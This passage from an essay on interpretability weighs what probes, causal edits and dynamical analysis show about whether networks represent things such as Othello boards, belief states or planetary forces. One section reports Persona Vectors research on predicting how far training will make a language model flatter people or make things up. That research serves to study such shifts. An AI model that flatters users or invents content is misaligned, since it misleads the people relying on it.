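Geiger and colleagues reply that the translations are complicated and hard to find, and that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with multi-layered non-linear networks. This is true of one algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its score stayed near 50%. But Sutter and colleagues did learn the translations for the other two equality algorithms and for the name task, so difficulty alone does not answer the objection.

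### Preferring simple translations

One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. A network seems more likely to use a variable that its later parts can read by adding up activations than one that takes another large network to read. In one of the language models that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear translation's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. The most flexible translation scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

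This makes the linear result look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the preference. The linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that it too can learn part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds that linear translations can link causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable researchers are looking for. A somewhat more expressive translation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

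Simple translations can also miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of an activation pattern stores which symbol it is, and the size of the pattern stores the symbol's position in the sequence. A rotation cannot separate the two, although the network evidently can. Restricting the translation reduces false discoveries, but it requires an assumption about how networks store information.

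Another approach compares networks with each other. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, regard a match with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements it. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two count duplicates. They produced 100 networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate, and compared their activations. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while sorting and counting programs scored 0.01. The activations revealed a difference in method that the networks' answers barely showed. This was a fair test because Sun and Toneva knew in advance which program each network followed, as Jonas and Kording had recommended.

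### Trying new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept even complicated translations as showing that a network implements an algorithm, because these translations give people control over the network. But they deny that every such claim explains much. Such a claim would be nearly enough if we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, but we usually also want to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after further training.

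Suppose a child succeeds at the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the child's use of the circuit. The child should then also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell the two apart. If the child fails, the state corresponding to B₂ represented at most sameness among the kinds of things in the original test.

Networks allow the same kind of test. Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names, and it scored poorly on sentences with another set. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable for their order. Ordinary tests had not revealed this because they used new sentences with familiar names. Test inputs should therefore be new and also differ from the training inputs in a respect that the claimed content makes irrelevant.

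A researcher can use the content they attribute to a state to predict which changes to a sentence will matter. If the state stands for the order of two names, changing the names should make no difference, but it should matter if the state stands for a particular pair of names. Someone with the weights could find out without considering either content, by running the network on every new sentence. Predicting the results before running it also lets the researcher test the content they chose, since the results may show that it was wrong.

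## What representational claims about trained networks have predicted

Anyone who can run a network can predict its output without representational claims, but researchers have used such claims to predict what pattern a network's activations will form before it is trained, what will happen when those activations are edited, and what a network will learn from new data. Some of these predictions were right and others were badly wrong.

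### Beliefs about a hidden source

Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and keeps repeating this cycle. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. If the first two digits are 01, the reader knows that the random digit comes next. If they are 10, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has a 50% chance of being 1 in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the reader saw 01 and has a 75% chance of being 1 if the reader saw 10.

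In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) claimed that trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, represent belief states in their activations. A belief state is the list of probabilities an ideal reader would give to the source's hidden states. They therefore predicted that a transformer would distinguish two sequences that give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. A transformer could apparently ignore this difference until it affected the next symbol, because it learns only to predict the next symbol and can look back at the whole sequence at every step.

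Shai and colleagues' main test used a source with three hidden states that prints A, B or C. A belief about which state the source is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this source, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They calculated the fractal from the source and then looked for a linear map from the 64 activations in the trained network's last layer to the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

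Another source prints two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Many different belief states about this source give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between the network's states closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched distances between next-digit forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). This result held only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers. Their theory allows for that, because the last layer only has to predict the next digit, but it does not predict which layers will hold the beliefs.

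The prediction of the fractal came from the source alone, before any network existed, so running a network could not have replaced it. Once the network was trained, someone running it could have recorded the same activations and, with the right plot, might have noticed the fractal. A dynamicist could in principle have predicted it by simulating the whole of training.

In a follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on symbols that each combined the outputs of five independent sources. A single joint belief about all five sources can vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs predict the next symbol equally well with only two dimensions each, or 10 in total. Accounting for 95% of the variation in the activations should take 135 dimensions if the network represents the joint belief and 10 if it represents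 separate beliefs, and in the trained network it took 11.

One can count the dimensions a network uses without knowing what they represent, but predicting about 10 of them requires knowing that the data have five parts. The same team also replaced some symbols at random, which makes separate beliefs about each part less accurate than a joint belief about all five. The networks still used about 10 dimensions early in training, and more later if the noise was heavy.

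### What the belief theory leaves out

The theory of ideal belief does not predict everything inside the network. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found the expected fractal at the end of a one-layer transformer but a different one halfway through. An ideal reader updates a belief one symbol at a time, starting each update from the last result. Attention, the part of a transformer that collects information from earlier symbols, can only add up a separate contribution from each. With this restriction in the equations, the researchers could predict the intermediate fractal too. For one source, they also predicted that the weight on a symbol would fall to 55% of its previous value with each further step back, and the measured weights agreed closely. To make these predictions, they needed to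 know how attention works as well as what the network's states were supposed to represent.

It is also unclear what the beliefs are about. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on sequences that a model with a single quantum bit can generate but no machine with a finite number of ordinary hidden states can. The trained networks' activations matched beliefs about the quantum bit, while those of untrained networks matched poorly. The networks ran on ordinary computers and were trained only on ordinary symbols. It therefore seems safer to say that their activations summarise what the past implies about the future, in as few dimensions as possible, than that they represent the actual machine behind the data. A sceptic could accept this safer description and make all the same predictions.

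These sources are much simpler than a language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, one for each value of the variable. The values were arranged in a ring. At each token (a word or part of one), the variable had a 95% chance of keeping its value and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Beliefs about the variable could be read from a small transformer trained on this text, with an R² of 0.49. But a second transformer, trained on text in which the variable could move to any other value, reached 0.41. Most of the first score therefore reflects recognising the current value from the words, which does not require information about the ring.

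Jerpelea also predicted that the average activations for the eight values would form a ring. They seemed to, but this could have been an artefact, because just after a change the activations still carry traces of the previous value, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the ring vanished from the two main dimensions. The true order still fitted the averages better than any of the other 2,519 circular orders, while in the comparison networks it ranked somewhere in the middle. This is better evidence than the readable beliefs, because the predicted order had only a 1 in 2,520 chance of ranking first by luck.

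### Boards in a network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that more than 99% of the moves Othello-GPT predicts are legal.

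The claim was that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. Suppose a row has an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then one of the player's own, so the player can legally move to the empty square. If the activations are edited to represent the middle disc as the player's, the network should stop predicting that move, unless another line makes it legal. In the 2022 experiments, such edits changed the predicted moves as expected, at least in certain situations. Without the idea of a board, anyone could still have run the edited network to see what it would do, but they would have had no reason to expect any particular move to disappear.

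The first description of the board, which labelled each square black, white or empty, turned out to be poor. Non-linear probes could read these labels, but linear probes did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes work once the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. This makes sense because the rule for a legal move, stated in those terms, is the same for both players. With the new labels, adding a vector to the activations was enough to control the network's moves.

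*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares both descriptions with the accuracy a probe could reach by using only where players had placed discs and ignoring every change of colour. The linear probe for black and white was right about 74% of the time, which is below this baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right about 99% of the time, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The result therefore went from weak to strong when researchers changed the content they attributed to the activations.

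Later work extended the finding to other networks and other games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks that learned several variants of the game. Researchers could edit a network's representation of the board in one variant using a probe from another, and this worked almost as well as using the variant's own probe. This held even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar, so comparing directions would have underestimated how well one probe could replace the other.

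### Does the network use the board to learn something new?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a further prediction. If a network has learned to represent games as boards, it should also do so when it learns a new task about them. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a few examples, and checked how the networks labelled other games. Two games that reach the same board should get the same label, and games that reach different boards should often get different ones.

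On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same label, and an otherwise identical untrained transformer scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. After learning Othello, four other kinds of network all improved on the first measure but got worse on the second.

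The networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still gave a board with exactly the right legal moves. These networks are therefore better described as carrying over enough of the board to find the legal moves than as carrying over the whole board.

This result is consistent with the success of the probes. A probe that is right about 98.6% of squares would get all 64 right only about 40% of the time if its errors were independent. The probes also show what information someone can read from the activations while the network plays, and the network may not rely on that information when it learns another task. Running the original network on more games would not have uncovered this, because its moves were nearly always legal.

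### Predicting a change of character

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues also predicted the effects of further training, this time on a language model's character. They looked for directions in the model's activations that go with traits such as flattery or making things up. They found the direction for flattery by subtracting the model's average activations when it was not flattering people from its average when it was. They then measured how much further a set of training examples lay in that direction than the model's own answers to the same questions. They used this difference to predict how flattering the model would become after training on the examples, and the predictions correlated well with the results.

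Running the model before this training would not have shown how the training would change it. Training it and testing the result would have, but the forecast is meant to avoid training a model on harmful data. The prediction is therefore useful in practice, although it is unclear whether it depends on the direction representing anything. The direction might make the model flatter people without representing flattery, as a throttle makes an engine run faster without representing speed. The forecast requires only knowing that the direction and the behaviour are correlated.

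### Orbits without Newton

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where the planets would go next were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. One might infer that it represents the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, which determine their motion in Newtonian mechanics. It should then be easy to teach the network to calculate the force on a planet, which is

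F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The prediction failed, because the network still predicted forces poorly after further training on examples of the correct ones. Vafa and colleagues then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a formula in which force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and not on distance. It found four other formulas for four other samples. When the program was run on the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

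In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues think the network failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. But even when Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary coordinates, the forces became easy to read only in networks that could use no more than two positions at a time.

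The reason is that two positions, a short time Δt apart, are enough to predict a third if one knows the acceleration:

next position ≈ 2 × (present position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration depends on the force, so a network given only two positions has to calculate something like the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Liu and colleagues' probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999 from networks given two positions, and about 0.9 from those given 100. The probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse more accurately from the networks given 100 positions. Those networks also predicted the orbits more accurately.

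Good predictions therefore don't show which of two things a network represents, but the information it receives can suggest which to look for. Liu and colleagues did not edit the representations of forces or ellipses to see whether the predicted orbits changed, so the networks plausibly use these representations, but this isn't certain.

### A readable trend that hardly affects the forecast

Networks that forecast time series, such as sales or temperatures, provide a clearer failure. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these networks on artificial series with known properties, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. They compared how accurately a linear probe could read a property to how much the forecast changed when that property changed.

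Suppose two series are the same except that one rises by 1 unit a day and the other by 2. If a network represents the slope and uses it to forecast, a probe should be able to read the slope, and the network's forecasts for the two series should move apart by about 1 unit a day. In 42 of the 63 combinations of network and property, the probe scored above 0.95, where 1 matches a well-informed observer. But the median response of the forecasts was only 0.46 of what it should have been, so in this example they would move apart by less than half a unit a day. Three networks responded to a change of slope in the wrong direction.

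Yang and colleagues could produce the right response by editing the activations directly, so the later layers were capable of producing it. The change in the input usually moved the activations in a different direction from this edit. They calculated the edit from the forecast they wanted, and they point out that its success does not show that the network normally uses that direction.

Here, running the network predicted its behaviour better than the probe did. Someone relying on the probe would have expected the forecasts to respond correctly, but trying two series with different slopes would have shown that they did not.

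### Predicting with fixed points

Dynamical analysis can also predict what a trained network will do without running it on every input. It works best for *recurrent* networks, which feed their state back into themselves at each step. A *fixed point* is a state that stays the same from one step to the next. Take a network with a single unit, whose new state depends on its last state h and an input x:

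new h = tanh(2h + x)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. With no input, the fixed points are 0 and about ±0.96. Near ±0.96, each step shrinks a small deviation to about a sixth of its size, so these two points are attractors. Near 0, each step roughly doubles the deviation, so the state moves away. The unit can therefore store one of two values.

One could describe the state as representing whether the last input pulse was positive or negative. If the state is −0.96 and a pulse of 2.5 arrives, the state jumps to about 0.53 and then climbs to 0.96, as this description implies. But a pulse of 1.5 moves the state only to about −0.39, and it falls back to −0.96. The fixed points explain both results, because the state climbs to 0.96 only if the pulse pushes it past 0. The representational description treats the second result as a mistake and doesn't specify how strong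 a pulse has to be.

In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks of several types on the same few tasks. The geometry of the activations differed between network types, but the fixed points and the routes between them formed much the same pattern. Someone who compared only the geometry might have concluded that the networks solved the tasks in different ways. In one task, the networks had to remember whether the latest pulse in each of three channels was positive or negative. There are eight possible combinations, so one would expect eight attractors. This prediction about the dynamics comes from knowing what the states have to keep track of.

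Language models are harder to analyse this way because new text keeps arriving. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 a thousand random numbers with an average of 300, then switched to numbers with an average of 700. The centre of the model's forecasts moved quickly to the new average, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues describe this as a path between two attractors, which depend on the input, since the model stays near one only while the numbers keep coming from the same source.

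Sarfati and colleagues also tried to make the model forecast numbers around 500 by moving its activations halfway along a straight line between the states for 300 and 700. The forecasts centred on 500 but were much too spread out. The states for different averages lie on a curve, so the midpoint of the straight line is not the state for 500. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed closer to what it should have been. The straight-line attempt failed because it assumed the right content but the wrong vehicle.

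Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, drew on measures that neuroscientists use to distinguish wakefulness from sleep. They combined two measures of how activations in the language model GPT-2 vary over time into a single score. The score was higher when the model worked through a reasoning task than when it repeated a word, produced very random text or had damaged upper layers. The score distinguishes kinds of text generation but does not predict what state the model will enter next. They recorded only from lower layers, and damage to upper layers can affect those only through the words the model writes and then reads back. The score may therefore reflect differences in the text as much as differences in how the model works.

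### Do these results show representation?

Several philosophical works treat the Othello experiments as evidence that the network represents the board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from the edits that the represented board causally determines the network's output, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also credits the network with an internal model of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further, concluding that the network has a systematic understanding of the game. Vafa and colleagues' results count against this stronger conclusion, because a system that understood the game should be able to use the board in a new task. They are less of a problem for the claim that the network represents enough of the board to choose a legal move.

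In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman argues that some of what language models do cannot be explained by the view that they merely memorise text and look up a likely continuation, and that representation is the only viable alternative. But ruling out a look-up table does not rule out the third explanation a dynamicist would offer, which describes how activations change according to the weights without mentioning what the activations stand for.

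Yetman's positive account may be more persuasive. Yetman holds that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature that the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Unlike Shea, Yetman does not require the behaviour to be successful. Someone who always holds a map upside down will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. Similarly, a forecasting network that reliably responds in the wrong direction to a change of slope could still represent the slope. A network whose forecasts do not depend on the slope would not represent it, no matter how accurately a probe can decode the slope from the network's states.

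In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Alex Grzankowski and colleagues consider two arguments against attributing mental states to language models. One is that the behaviour that suggests a mental state breaks down in new situations, and the other is that something else explains it, such as training to predict text. They find neither argument decisive. They think people may sometimes attribute beliefs and desires to these models in an undemanding sense, but urge more caution about consciousness.

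The results on orbits illustrate the first argument and its limits. The network's failure with forces is evidence that it did not represent Newtonian quantities, but a similar network may still have represented ellipses. The second argument is weaker against inner representations, because explaining how a network acquired a state does not compete with explaining what the state does. Training on lists of moves explains why Othello-GPT has states that track the board, much as natural selection explains why frogs have cells that respond to bugs.

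Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between models does not determine what their states represent. They are responding to researchers who found that the activations of large models become more alike as the models improve, and who suggested that this happens because the models all come to represent the same reality. A state that responds to dogs, and sometimes to horses in bad light, might represent dogs or anything that looks like a dog, and finding the same state in a second model would not show which. They also cite a 2026 study in which much of the reported similarity disappeared after the researchers corrected for chance matches, which become more common in larger models.

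Landau and Keren recommend studying what later parts of a model do with a state in a particular task. The Othello networks show why the choice of task matters. A network would predict the same legal moves whether it represented the whole board or only enough of it to find those moves, so researchers would have to train it on another task to tell which it represented.
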